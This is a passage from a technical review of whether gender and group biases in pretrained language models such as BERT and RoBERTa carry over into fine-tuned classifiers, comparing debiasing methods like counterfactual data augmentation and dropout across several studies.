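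They continued pre-training the public BERT large model on Wikipedia text for 100,000 steps, which took three and a half hours on Google's specialised chips. They tried dropout rates of 10%, 15% and 20%, and reported the combination with the lowest gender correlations, which was 15% for attention and 20% for activations. For ALBERT, the best rate was 5%.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

CDA changes the corpus by automatically swapping each gendered word in Wikipedia sentences for its counterpart, so that "the man who pioneered the church" becomes "the woman who pioneered the church". In the version that Webster and colleagues preferred, the model trains on both the original and altered sentences.

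Adding the altered copies changes how often each pronoun appears, and so changes which prediction gives the lowest training loss. Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about surgeons washing their hands, 80 with "his" and 20 with "her". The altered copies have 20 with "his" and 80 with "her". The originals and copies together contain 100 of each, so the loss is now lowest when the model gives each pronoun a probability of 50%.

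Webster and colleagues also tried continuing to train a public model on only the altered sentences. In the example, the model would then see "her" in 80% of the new sentences. They found that this method changed the gender correlations more but sometimes overcorrected, so that the model associated occupations with the opposite gender. For their main results, they therefore pre-trained new models from scratch on both the original and the altered sentences, which took 36 hours for BERT large.

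The table shows results for the large versions of both models. Lower values are better in the first five rows, and higher values are better in the last three. The biography slope measures how much the gender gap in true-positive rates changes with the share of women in an occupation.

| Measure | BERT | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
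| Pronoun correlation | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Similarity correlation | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Biography slope | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| DisCo, gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, first names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Pronoun accuracy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Similarity accuracy | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
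| Biography accuracy | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

CDA and dropout both lowered the gender correlations on the pronoun and similarity tasks, in both models. CDA did this with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout lowered BERT's score on the pronoun task by five points, which fits the concern that dropout also weakens useful associations. It also lowered BERT's average accuracy on the similarity task, but the standard deviation over five runs was 0.15, so one or two bad runs may be responsible.

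CDA's most striking result, the fall in correlation from 0.56 to 0.06 on the similarity task, is also uncertain. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.21, so some of them probably had a noticeable positive or negative correlation.

The comparisons in the table do not fully isolate the effects of dropout and CDA. The baseline is the public model, which did not receive the 100,000 extra training steps that the higher-dropout models did, so the extra training may explain part of their improvement. The CDA models started from new random weights, and changing the pre-training seed alone can shift the pronoun correlation by several tenths. Webster and colleagues also chose the dropout rates using the scores they report, which tends to make the results look better than they would on a fresh test.

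### Testing CDA across 25 seeds

Sellam and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty for CDA. In their example, a hypothetical developer measures a gender correlation of 0.35 in one checkpoint and 0.25 after some correction. Applying the same correction from the start of pre-training gives 0.30. Without knowing how much the scores vary by seed, the developer cannot tell whether the correction works or which version is better.

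They therefore continued pre-training each of their 25 BERT models for 50,000 steps with CDA. They could then compare each corrected model with its own starting point, which largely cancelled out differences between seeds. The average correlation on the pronoun task fell from 0.423 to 0.261, while accuracy hardly changed.

To test whether the fall of 0.162 could be due to chance, they used a method they call the Multi-Bootstrap. It repeatedly samples the 25 seeds and the 60 occupations at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. Only about one in a thousand samples showed no improvement, so the benefit is unlikely to depend on a few lucky seeds or unusual occupations.

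The scores of individual models still overlapped, ranging from about 0.1 to 0.7 before the correction and from 0.0 to 0.4 after it. A researcher who compared one ordinary model with one unrelated CDA model could easily have found no benefit, or a much larger one.

Sellam and colleagues also pre-trained 25 new models with CDA from scratch. Their average correlation was even lower, at 0.192, but the difference from the models with 50,000 extra steps was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). It would have appeared significant (p = 0.005) if the researchers had accounted for random variation between seeds but treated the 60 occupations as fixed. Adding 50,000 steps with CDA to an existing model may therefore be nearly as good as a complete CDA run, which takes two million.

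Broader changes to the corpus have less predictable effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 causal models that differed in their pre-training text. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Mixing two corpora could also produce a higher StereoSet score than either corpus alone. CDA is more predictable because it changes the frequencies that the gender tests measure.

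### From names A–M to names N–Z

A targeted method can miss associations that its word list does not cover. The list that Webster and colleagues used had no first names, so a sentence about a nurse called Maria kept the name in both copies. This may be why CDA reduced BERT's DisCo score for gendered nouns from 1.0 to 0.1 but left the score for names almost unchanged.

One experiment tested whether CDA works on words outside its word list by swapping only names that begin with the letters A to M. The replacement name had the same gender as the original in one version, the opposite gender in another, and a random gender in a third. The experiment continued the pre-training of BERT large for 100,000 steps and then measured DisCo separately for the swapped names, for names from N to Z, and for gendered nouns.

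| DisCo score | Public model | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Gendered nouns | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Random replacement worked best. It also lowered the scores for names and nouns that the program had never swapped, which Webster and colleagues took as a sign that CDA weakens the model's association between a context and some concept of gender, not just its associations with individual names.

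The evidence for this is modest. The score for names from N to Z fell by only 0.5, compared with 2.7 for the swapped names, and the experiment used one model. Replacing names with others of the same gender also lowered the score for names from A to M from 3.9 to 2.5, even though it preserves the link between gender and context. Some of the improvement on the swapped names must therefore have another cause, such as the extra training or mixing up what the model had learned about particular names.

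### Whether the changes survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could undo all of this if the task data contain the same correlations. Webster and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of BERT large on STS-B: the public model, the one with more dropout and the one with CDA. They first trained only the output layer on a frozen encoder, then trained the whole network, measuring accuracy and gender correlation throughout.

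Both scores started low and generally rose together, although the gender correlation sometimes stayed near zero. The two corrected models remained below the public one throughout. Webster and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning reintroduces gendered correlations, but that the changes in pre-training make a model somewhat resistant to them.

The three models trained on the same STS-B sentence pairs, so the public model's higher correlation must come from its different starting point. The rise during fine-tuning is less informative, because it does not prove that the STS-B data taught the model the correlation. The new output layer has to learn how to use the encoder's features, and if gender is among them, the correlation will appear as that layer learns the task.

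In a second test, Webster and colleagues froze part of the encoder before fine-tuning, from the embeddings up to 23 of the 24 layers. The corrected models had lower gender correlations than the public model at every setting, and the CDA model had the lowest. The CDA model was also as accurate as the public model however many layers were frozen.

The dropout model lost accuracy when most of its layers were frozen, which suggests that the extra dropout had removed some useful features. Fine-tuning could partly make up for the loss only if enough layers were free to change. Freezing more than 16 layers reduced this model's gender correlation further, and with 16 frozen it was still fairly accurate. The researchers did not run either test on ALBERT, because its layers share weights.

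Webster and colleagues concluded from these results that it should be possible to correct a model once, in pre-training, and carry the benefit over to any number of tasks. Webster announced that Google would release the corrected checkpoints, called Zari, for other developers to use.

The correction was tested with the whole network fine-tuned on only two tasks, STS-B and Bias in Bios, and it helped on only one of them. The improvements on the pronoun task, including those that Sellam and colleagues confirmed across 25 seeds, come from frozen encoders, so fine-tuning could not have restored the correlation. DisCo involves no fine-tuning.

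STS-B has only about 5,700 training pairs, so three passes at 32 pairs per update take about 540 updates, compared with about 37,000 for MNLI. A correction that survives 540 updates might not survive many more. Training a model to rate the similarity of everyday sentences probably also does less to restore the link between gender and occupation than training it to sort biographies.

The biographies are the harder test because there are nearly 400,000 of them, and most of the surgeons among them are men. Neither dropout nor CDA lowered the slope in either model, and the slope was slightly higher with CDA (0.32 instead of 0.29 for BERT, and 0.38 instead of 0.36 for ALBERT). Errors in the automatic labels, or real differences in how biographies describe men and women, may have kept the slope from falling. The classifiers may also have relearned the correlation from the biographies. The experiment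 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Planting a bias in image models

Researchers studying the association between gender and occupation can rarely be sure that the task data are free of it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* by inventing an association. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and pre-trained an image classifier on the altered collection. They then fine-tuned the classifier on other image tasks in which the square never appeared.

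To measure the inherited bias, the researchers added the square to test images that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly, and counted how often the model then misclassified them. It did so more often than models whose pre-training images had no squares. The effect appeared across a range of tasks, both when they trained only the last layer and, more weakly, when they fine-tuned the whole network. The explanation is the same as in Kumar and colleagues' analysis of text without pronouns: if a feature never occurs in the task data, little in fine-tuning pushes the model to change how it responds to that feature.

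The bias carried over even when only a small fraction of the pre-training images contained a square, and adding more squares did not reliably make the fine-tuned model more sensitive to them.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the square at random to images of every class in the task data, so that it no longer predicted the class. Some of the bias remained when they trained only the last layer, but fine-tuning the whole network removed it. Task data in which an inherited association does not hold can thus correct it, provided that the encoder is also trained.

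Natural associations behaved similarly. In one experiment, the researchers pre-trained a model on photographs in which men were mostly old and women mostly young. After fine-tuning on women only, with equal numbers of old and young faces, the model was still more likely to judge men to be old. When the encoder was frozen, the bias persisted even if the fine-tuning data included balanced numbers of men and women. A bias can also carry over when no one has deliberately exaggerated it in the pre-training data. Ordinary ImageNet models associate yellow circles with tennis balls. CIFAR-10 has no tennis balls, but adding yellow circles to its images affected the answers of models fine-tuned from ImageNet, while models trained on CIFAR-10 alone were unaffected.

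Two papers from 2023 suggest that in image models the task data often outweigh pre-training. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agree that fine-tuned models can inherit biases, but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with little loss of performance. *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning* (2023) reports that models kept more of their original gender biases after fine-tuning on the smaller of two data sets. If text models behave the same way, more of a correction made in pre-training should remain after fine-tuning on a small data set like STS-B than on a large one like the biographies.

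### Swapping the fine-tuning data between models

The experiments so far vary only the pre-trained model, so they cannot compare its influence with that of the task data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) varied both. It studied 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

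The researchers fine-tuned two language models with different designs, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, which consist of requests with suitable answers. Each set had originally been used to fine-tune one of the models, and the researchers called the exchange "cross-tuning". They used three seeds for each combination of model and data. If the biases come from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same set should have similar biases, and if they come from pre-training, versions of the same pre-trained model should have similar biases.

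The pre-trained model affected the fine-tuned models' biases more than the instruction data did. Itzhak and colleagues described each fine-tuned model by its 32 bias scores and calculated the distances between models. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model were on average 1.18 apart, and those from different ones 1.33. When grouped by instruction data, models were 1.24 apart within groups and 1.28 between them. The pattern is clear but not strong, since even models with the same pre-training differed considerably.

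The pattern is similar for individual biases. In one test of whether beliefs distort logical reasoning, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50. After the instruction data was swapped, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones.

The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so it might preserve more of the pre-trained model than ordinary fine-tuning. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned. A more serious limitation is that OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, so the biases can be attributed to the pre-trained model as a whole but not to its corpus specifically. Instruction data also cover many tasks at once, and may do less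 to change any one association than 400,000 biographies do.

Yahia and colleagues also found that the overall bias scores of several causal models changed little after pre-training, although some types of bias shifted. These scores measure which of two sentences a model prefers, so they do not show what it would predict on a task.

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned two masked models, mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali, on several collections of Bengali texts labelled for sentiment. Even with the same pre-trained model, the direction of the gender bias could change with the collection. BanglaBERT produced fewer classifiers than mBERT with a consistent bias towards one gender, religion or nationality, and the researchers describe it as more malleable during fine-tuning. How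 much of a bias comes from the task data may therefore depend on the pre-trained model.

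## Experiments on how much comes from the task data instead

Researchers can test how much bias the task data produces alone by fine-tuning a network that was never pre-trained. Steed and colleagues did this with RoBERTa base (125 million weights). They gave the network random weights, trained it on the same biographies or comments as the ordinary pre-trained model, and compared the biases of the resulting classifiers. In further experiments they altered the pre-trained model or the task data.

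### Classifiers with and without pre-training

Steed and colleagues compared classifiers with and without pre-training on the biographies without names or pronouns. For each occupation, they took the logarithm of the ratio of true-positive rates (she/her to he/him), averaged over ten runs. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93, so both classifiers put women at a disadvantage in largely the same occupations. The biographies alone are enough to produce this pattern.

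For the toxic comments, they compared false-positive rates for 50 terms that refer to social groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim". The correlation was 0.64, so the comments alone produce much of the pattern, though less than in the previous experiment.

They also tried milder changes that affect only the embeddings. One was to add random noise. Another was SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which the embeddings of male and female words differ most and subtracts each embedding's component along them:

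new embedding = old embedding − γ × component along the gender directions

The standard setting, γ = 1, removes the component. Steed and colleagues went up to γ = 50, which reverses the component's direction and makes it 49 times as strong as the original.

The table shows how closely the biases after each change correlate with those of the unmodified model.

| Change | Biographies, before fine-tuning | Biographies, after fine-tuning | Comments, before fine-tuning | Comments, after fine-tuning |
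|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.08 | 0.93 | −0.21 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Uniform noise | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| SentDebias, γ = 50 | 0.87 | 0.96 | – | – |

On the biographies, the changes that most disturbed the pre-trained model's biases were not the ones that most disturbed the classifier's, which is evidence against the classifier taking its biases from the pre-trained model. Uniform noise left the order of the pronoun scores almost intact but changed the classifier's pattern of bias more than random weights did. SentDebias lowered the pronoun scores as intended, yet surgeons with he/him biographies were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as surgeons with she/her biographies.

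SentDebias and the noise are weak tests, however, because all the layers above the embeddings keep their pre-trained weights, and an association can be stored there too. Random weights are the stronger test, but they also reduced the classifier's accuracy, from 86.3% to 80.4% on the biographies and from 94.3% to 67.4% on the comments.

The one exception to the general result was also in the comments, where random weights or noisy embeddings moved the median bias modestly towards zero. The largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink, and some grew. A plausible reason is that many of the 50 terms are rare in the comments, so a classifier has to rely on what it learned about them in pre-training. "Gay" is common enough in the toxic comments for a network to learn the association from them alone.

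Some of the reduction could come from measuring bias as a ratio. Suppose a good classifier flags 5% of all harmless comments and 25% of those that contain a certain word, while a poor one flags 25% and 50%. The ratio falls from 5 to 2, although the gap widens from 20 to 25 percentage points. But the ratio is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, because the median bias also fell with uniform noise, where the classifier was still 93.1% accurate.

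### A regression with both sources

In the unmodified model, bias before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.43 across the occupations and 0.59 across the group terms. Since this alone does not show transfer, Steed and colleagues tried to separate the two sources. For the biographies, they estimated

log(ratio of true-positive rates) = β₁ × pronoun score + β₂ × share of she/her biographies + adjustments for template and model

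Across all the pre-trained models, β₁ was −0.018 and β₂ was 0.633. An occupation with 10 percentage points more she/her biographies has a 6.5% higher ratio (e^0.0633 = 1.065). Lowering the pronoun score by 0.3, about as much as SentDebias did for nurses, goes with a ratio only 0.5% higher. Under the transfer hypothesis, the ratio should fall instead, because a weaker link between an occupation and "she" should make the classifier recognise fewer of its women. In the unmodified model, the pronoun scores accounted for 3% of the variation in the ratios, and adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50%.

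The share of women in the task data clearly predicts the gaps better than the pronoun score does, but it is less certain that it causes them. RoBERTa's pre-training text included many web pages, and women probably made up a similar share of the surgeons there as in the web biographies. The share in the biographies could therefore measure the inherited association better than a handful of templates does, in which case the regression would attribute some of the influence of pre-training to the task data.

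β₂ was higher in the untrained networks (0.74) than in the unmodified pre-trained model (0.49). Since the untrained networks had no pre-training, the relationship in them must come from the biographies. The lower value after pre-training fits the earlier evidence that pre-training can make a classifier less dependent on accidental cues.

For the comments, the regression supports a larger role for pre-training. Across all the pre-trained models, a 0.1 increase (about one standard deviation) in the negative sentiment that the model linked to a group was associated with a 3.7% higher false-positive rate. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of the group's mentions that were toxic was associated with a 6.3% higher rate. Steed and colleagues conclude that the task data explain most of the correlation in both tasks, but their tables support this only for the biographies. For the unmodified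 model on the comments, adding the toxic share to the regression barely changed the coefficient for inherited sentiment (from 0.569 to 0.568). With an alternative measure of bias before fine-tuning, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant.

### Rebalancing the biographies

Steed and colleagues tested whether the share of women in the task data causes the gaps by discarding biographies of the more common gender in each occupation until both were equally frequent. The gaps hardly changed, and the new gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of this work with BERT base and also found that rebalancing had little effect.

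The remaining gaps seem to come from pre-training, since gender no longer helps a classifier predict occupation when the data are balanced. But they could also remain because male and female surgeons' biographies describe their work differently, or because balancing the number of people does not balance the words and phrases in their biographies. Steed and colleagues report the effect of rebalancing only for the pre-trained model, so their results don't include a comparison with an untrained network.

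Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, made that comparison on tasks unrelated to gender. One of their data sets was SNLI, which has the same task as MNLI. In its training data, the word "nobody" occurs in 2,368 pairs labelled "contradiction" and in only 13 with another label. The researchers weighted the training examples to spread thousands of words as evenly as possible over the labels. After fine-tuning, they checked whether a model was still more accurate when a word occurred with its usual label than when it did not.

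RoBERTa large still had a strong bias of this kind on two of the three data sets, and small networks without pre-training had it on all three. So if rebalancing fails, that is not evidence that the model inherited its bias from pre-training.

Serrano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure. First, 13 examples of "nobody" with an unusual label give a model little variety to learn from, however much weight they receive. Second, reweighting made pairs of neighbouring words less balanced. In SNLI, the average imbalance fell from 0.057 to 0.040 for single words but rose from 0.059 to 0.122 for a sample of word pairs. A network can relearn the original bias from those pairs. Biographies are longer than the sentences in SNLI, so they give a classifier even more combinations to use.

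Baksi and colleagues had more success when they removed words that indirectly reveal gender. They used BERT's own representations to find words close to "he" or "she", checked them by hand and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. The pre-trained model's gaps then shrank in every occupation. Deleting words by their position along a gender direction in word2vec embeddings had a similar effect.

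According to the abstract of their paper, even slight changes to word co-occurrence in the task data significantly affect a pre-trained model's bias. The findings listed in the introduction limit such effects to models without pre-training. Their experiments support neither statement fully, because in the pre-trained model resampling failed but deleting 75 words worked.

The success also doesn't show whether the bias came from pre-training or from the task data. Baksi and colleagues appear to have deleted the words from the whole collection, including the test biographies. A classifier cannot apply an association with "mother" to a text that lacks the word, wherever it learned the association.

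### Removing every mention of a group

To reveal an inherited association, researchers have to remove a word from the training data but leave it in the test data. In one version of their experiment, Steed and colleagues removed every mention of the group terms from the training comments, so the task data contained no evidence about whether "gay" is an insult. Each figure in the table is the correlation between a classifier's biases and those of the ordinary pre-trained classifier.

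| | Mentions kept | All mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 1 (the reference) | 0.93 |
| Not pre-trained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

With the mentions removed, the pre-trained model kept its pattern of bias, while the model without pre-training lost it. The pattern must have come from pre-training, so fine-tuned models inherit associations that the task data neither support nor contradict. The low accuracy of the model without pre-training does not explain the difference, because the same kind of model reproduced much of the pattern when the mentions were present. Removing only the toxic mentions gave similar results (0.99 with pre-training and −0.11 without).

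Steed and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa relies on how people used the terms in its pre-training text, where "gay" was often an insult. Pre-training may have taught the model only that "gay" occurs in similar contexts to certain insults, rather than a ready-made hostile stereotype. Fine-tuning on the comments would then teach it that those insults are toxic, and the model would generalize this to "gay". In that case, the error would require both stages.

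The table also shows that similar biases with and without pre-training do not prove that the pre-trained model inherited nothing. Steed and colleagues found that even a few mentions of a term in the task data were enough for a network without pre-training to show the same biases as a pre-trained one. Either source is enough to produce the pattern here, so it disappears only when both are removed. The correlation of 0.93 on the biographies is equally consistent with a classifier that inherited nothing and one that inherited an association and then learned it again.

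These correlations show which groups a classifier treats worst but don't measure how badly it treats them. If removing the mentions had halved every bias on the logarithmic scale, the correlation with the original biases would still be 1.

The result resembles that of Salman and colleagues' experiment with yellow squares in photographs, where the fine-tuning images contained no squares either. Wang and Russakovsky think the inherited bias persisted there because part of the network was frozen. Freezing can explain only some of the bias, since a weaker effect remained when Salman and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network.

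An experiment on film reviews gives further evidence that fine-tuned models inherit bias from pre-training. Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, fine-tuned seven public models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, to judge whether a review was positive. They trained on the original reviews, on reviews without gendered words, and on a set with a male and a female version of each review. Using three lists of gendered words, they produced 63 classifiers. To measure bias, they made all the gendered words in a test review male, then female, and compared the sentiment scores of the two versions.

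The scores differed significantly in 57 of the 63 classifiers. Of these, 41 favoured the male version and 16 the female one. Removing or balancing the gendered words in the training reviews made little difference in most cases, and the choice of pre-trained model mattered more. With the longest word list, BERT base had an average absolute difference of 0.0056 after training on the original reviews, 0.0060 with the gendered words removed and 0.0055 with them balanced. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the biases are more likely to come from the pre-trained models than from the reviews.

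The task data did matter for ALBERT large, which had the strongest bias. Its difference fell from 0.0172 to 0.0114 with the words removed and to 0.0101 with them balanced. All of these differences are small on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment included no untrained networks. It also used only one checkpoint of each public model, so some of the variation between models may come from their pre-training seeds.

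### Bias that rises during fine-tuning

Kaneko and colleagues tested whether a correction made before fine-tuning lasts. They took seven pre-trained versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT and applied CDA, higher dropout and all-layer token-level debiasing separately to each. The last method trains the model to remove gender information from the representations in every layer while preserving the rest of their meaning. They applied each method by training the pre-trained model further on news commentary. Including the originals, this made 28 models.

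All three debiasing methods lowered bias on the intrinsic measures (StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA). After fine-tuning, the debiased models were mostly less biased than the originals on the STS-B similarity task, but often more biased on the biographies and on natural language inference. In one BERT base model, token-level debiasing improved all three intrinsic scores but worsened all three task scores.

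Kaneko and colleagues think data set size helps to explain this. STS-B is far smaller than MNLI or their training set of 251,000 biographies, so fine-tuning on it overwrites less. They also counted gendered words in the three data sets. Male words outnumbered female ones by 1.6 to 1 in STS-B, 1.7 to 1 in the biographies and 2.5 to 1 in MNLI. The number of models that became more biased rose with this ratio. But the larger data sets also had the higher ratios, and three data sets are too few to separate the effects of size and imbalance.

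To track the bias, the researchers saved checkpoints of BERT base and RoBERTa large every 500 updates, up to 5,500. Bias rose on all three tasks in both the original and the corrected models, and the benefit of the corrections gradually shrank. Some corrected models were more biased than the originals even at the first checkpoints.

The rise may only reflect the new output layer learning to use gender information already in the encoder. The shrinking difference between corrected and original models is better evidence of the task data's influence, because both start with an untrained output layer.

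The same number of updates also amounts to a different number of passes over each task's data. With the batch sizes that Kaneko and colleagues considered (16 to 64 examples), 5,500 updates are between 15 and 62 passes over STS-B, far more than developers normally use, but at most about one and a half passes over the biographies. A correction that fades late in the STS-B run might therefore have lasted through fine-tuning of ordinary length.

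The researchers then compared how the intrinsic and extrinsic measures rank the 28 models. Their statistic, Kendall's τ, considers every pair of models:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders) / all pairs

The 28 models form 378 pairs. If the two measures order three quarters of the pairs the same way and the rest in opposite ways, τ is 0.5. The first figure in each table cell uses intrinsic scores from before fine-tuning, and the second uses intrinsic scores from after it. Asterisks mark statistically significant values.

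| Bias on the task | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | AULA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.17 / −0.17 | −0.20 / 0.11 |
| Similarity | 0.53* / 0.38* | −0.08 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.13 |
| Inference | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.30* / 0.17 |

Before fine-tuning, only two of the nine values were significant, and none of the three for the biographies was. If fine-tuning just copied the task data's biases into the encoder, the rankings should have agreed more closely when the encoder was measured after fine-tuning. They did in only three of the nine cases. The 28 models are also four variants of each of seven originals, so they provide less independent information than 28 unrelated models would.

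### Learning from labels instead of masked words

Kaneko and colleagues propose that models relearn bias from biased text and from biased labels. They say a model can learn the association in a sentence such as "All Muslims are terrorists" through the masking objective during fine-tuning. With biased labels, if an annotator decides that "A nurse is walking" implies "A woman is walking", the model learns a stereotype from the label even though neither sentence expresses one.

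The masking explanation does not fit their own experiment. They describe fine-tuning with only the task labels, without training the model to predict hidden words. A hostile sentence can then change the weights only through the error in predicting its label, so the model does not learn to link "Muslims" and "terrorists" merely because they appear in the same sentence. The masking objective would matter if a developer continued pre-training on the task's text before fine-tuning, as some do to adapt a model to a new subject.

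The explanation based on labels does fit, and it doesn't require the annotators to be prejudiced. The occupation labels in the biographies are mostly accurate, but because most of the surgeons are men, any sign that the subject is male helps predict "surgeon". The ratio of male to female words in the whole data set is a poor guide to this effect, because a model could train on twice as many male words as female ones and learn no association between gender and occupation if the ratio were the same for every label.

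A corrected model may also have kept the association. The intrinsic tests measure which words a model predicts, and a method can even out those predictions while leaving gender easy to extract from the encoder. Fine-tuning would then only have to connect that information to the labels. This could explain why some corrected models were as biased as the originals so early in fine-tuning.

### Corrections that carry over

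Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a different kind of correction. They fine-tuned RoBERTa base on one labelled task while reducing its bias, discarded the output layer, then fine-tuned the encoder on a second task without correction.

To reduce bias against social groups, they penalised the model for relying on the words that name them:

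loss = ordinary task loss + α × sum of (change in the prediction when a group word is removed)²

They also used adversarial training to reduce dialect or gender bias. A second classifier is trained to detect the dialect or gender from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

The table shows results for detecting hate speech in posts from the social network Gab and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The scores are summed differences in false-positive rates on template sentences, so lower values are better.

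| First task, then second task | Second task only | Both, no correction | Both, first corrected | Second task only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab, then the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Correcting the first stage helped in all three cases, though always less than correcting the final task directly. When both stages used posts from Gab, most of the improvement came from the correction. When the stages used different data, most of the improvement came from training on a related task first, whether or not that training was corrected. In the second row, the correction made a difference of only 1.8, less than the corrected result's standard deviation of 3.3.

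The method failed on gender. A pronoun resolver that Jin and colleagues trained only on OntoNotes had a WinoBias gap of 8.0 points between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Training on the biographies first raised the gap to 10.5, and correcting the biography stage lowered it only to 9.3, which was still worse than not using the biographies at all. Attempts to correct several kinds of bias at once also gave mixed results. After one attempt with Stormfront posts and a collection of tweets, the score on Gab was 21.3, compared with 12.4 for the same training without the correction.

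Jin and colleagues suggest that the correction lasts because of the gradients at the end of the first stage, when removing a group word hardly affects the prediction and small changes to the weights hardly alter that effect. The next task's early updates are therefore unlikely to restore the word's influence. In their measurements, both quantities stayed small throughout the second stage.

Freezing the encoder preserved a correction even better, as expected, in only one of three tests. After training on Stormfront, freezing lowered the score on Gab from 12.2 to 7.8. In the opposite direction, it raised the score from 6.9 to 8.2 and made the classifier much worse at recognising harmless newspaper sentences that mention the same groups. Jin and colleagues suspect that an output layer on a frozen encoder is too inflexible and relies on simple, misleading cues.

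Kaneko and colleagues present their results as a contradiction of this work, but Jin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning partially preserves a correction, which is compatible with a benefit that fades. Jin and colleagues tested one model on six data sets, two of them about gender. Kaneko and colleagues write that the earlier study tested one model on two data sets about gender, and that Jin and colleagues considered corrected models unaffected by fine-tuning.

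The disagreement with Webster and colleagues, who concluded that corrected models resist relearning, is also smaller than it looks. In both papers, CDA reduced bias on STS-B but did not help on the biographies. Webster and colleagues based their conclusion mainly on STS-B, while Kaneko and colleagues gave more weight to the two larger data sets. The size and content of the task data can explain much of the difference.

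The length of the correction seems a less likely explanation. Kaneko and colleagues added a short phase of CDA to finished models, whereas Webster and colleagues used CDA throughout pre-training for their main results, which might have left less of the association to revive. However, *The MultiBERTs* found no significant difference between a complete CDA run and 50,000 extra steps of CDA, at least with a frozen encoder. Even the models that Webster and colleagues trained from scratch showed no improvement on the biographies.

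*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) went further, rewriting references to demographic groups throughout RoBERTa's 160-gigabyte training corpus and training a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. FairBERTa had better fairness scores overall than a RoBERTa model trained on the same amount of text, and it was about as accurate on standard tasks. To find out whether longer corrective training has a more lasting effect, researchers would have to fine-tune FairBERTa and a more briefly corrected model on the same large, biased task.

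### Nineteen data sets and two models

*From Global to Local* (2025) argues that different CLIP models, which match images with text, converge to the same representations when developers adapt them to the same language model. According to the paper, this makes their earlier biases "largely irrelevant". If so, the choice of CLIP model would matter little for bias after this adaptation.

*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* gives more mixed evidence on masked models. The researchers trained mBERT and BanglaBERT on each of 19 labelled Bengali datasets and tested the 38 resulting sentiment classifiers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the identity they expressed. In one pair, both sentences say that water is an important element of the environment, but the first uses the word for water common in Bangladesh and the second uses the word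 common in India. After training on one of the datasets, mBERT scored the first sentence 0.98 and the second 0.11, on a scale where 1 is most positive.

Of the classifiers, 23 gave higher scores to sentences about men and 9 to sentences about women. For 9 of the 19 collections, classifiers from both pre-trained models favoured the same gender, as they would if the task data determined the bias. For 4 collections they favoured opposite genders. With two of these, for example, mBERT favoured women and BanglaBERT favoured men. For the remaining 6, only one of the two classifiers had a consistent preference. The same labelled examples can therefore lead to opposite biases, depending on which pre-trained model is fine-tuned on them.

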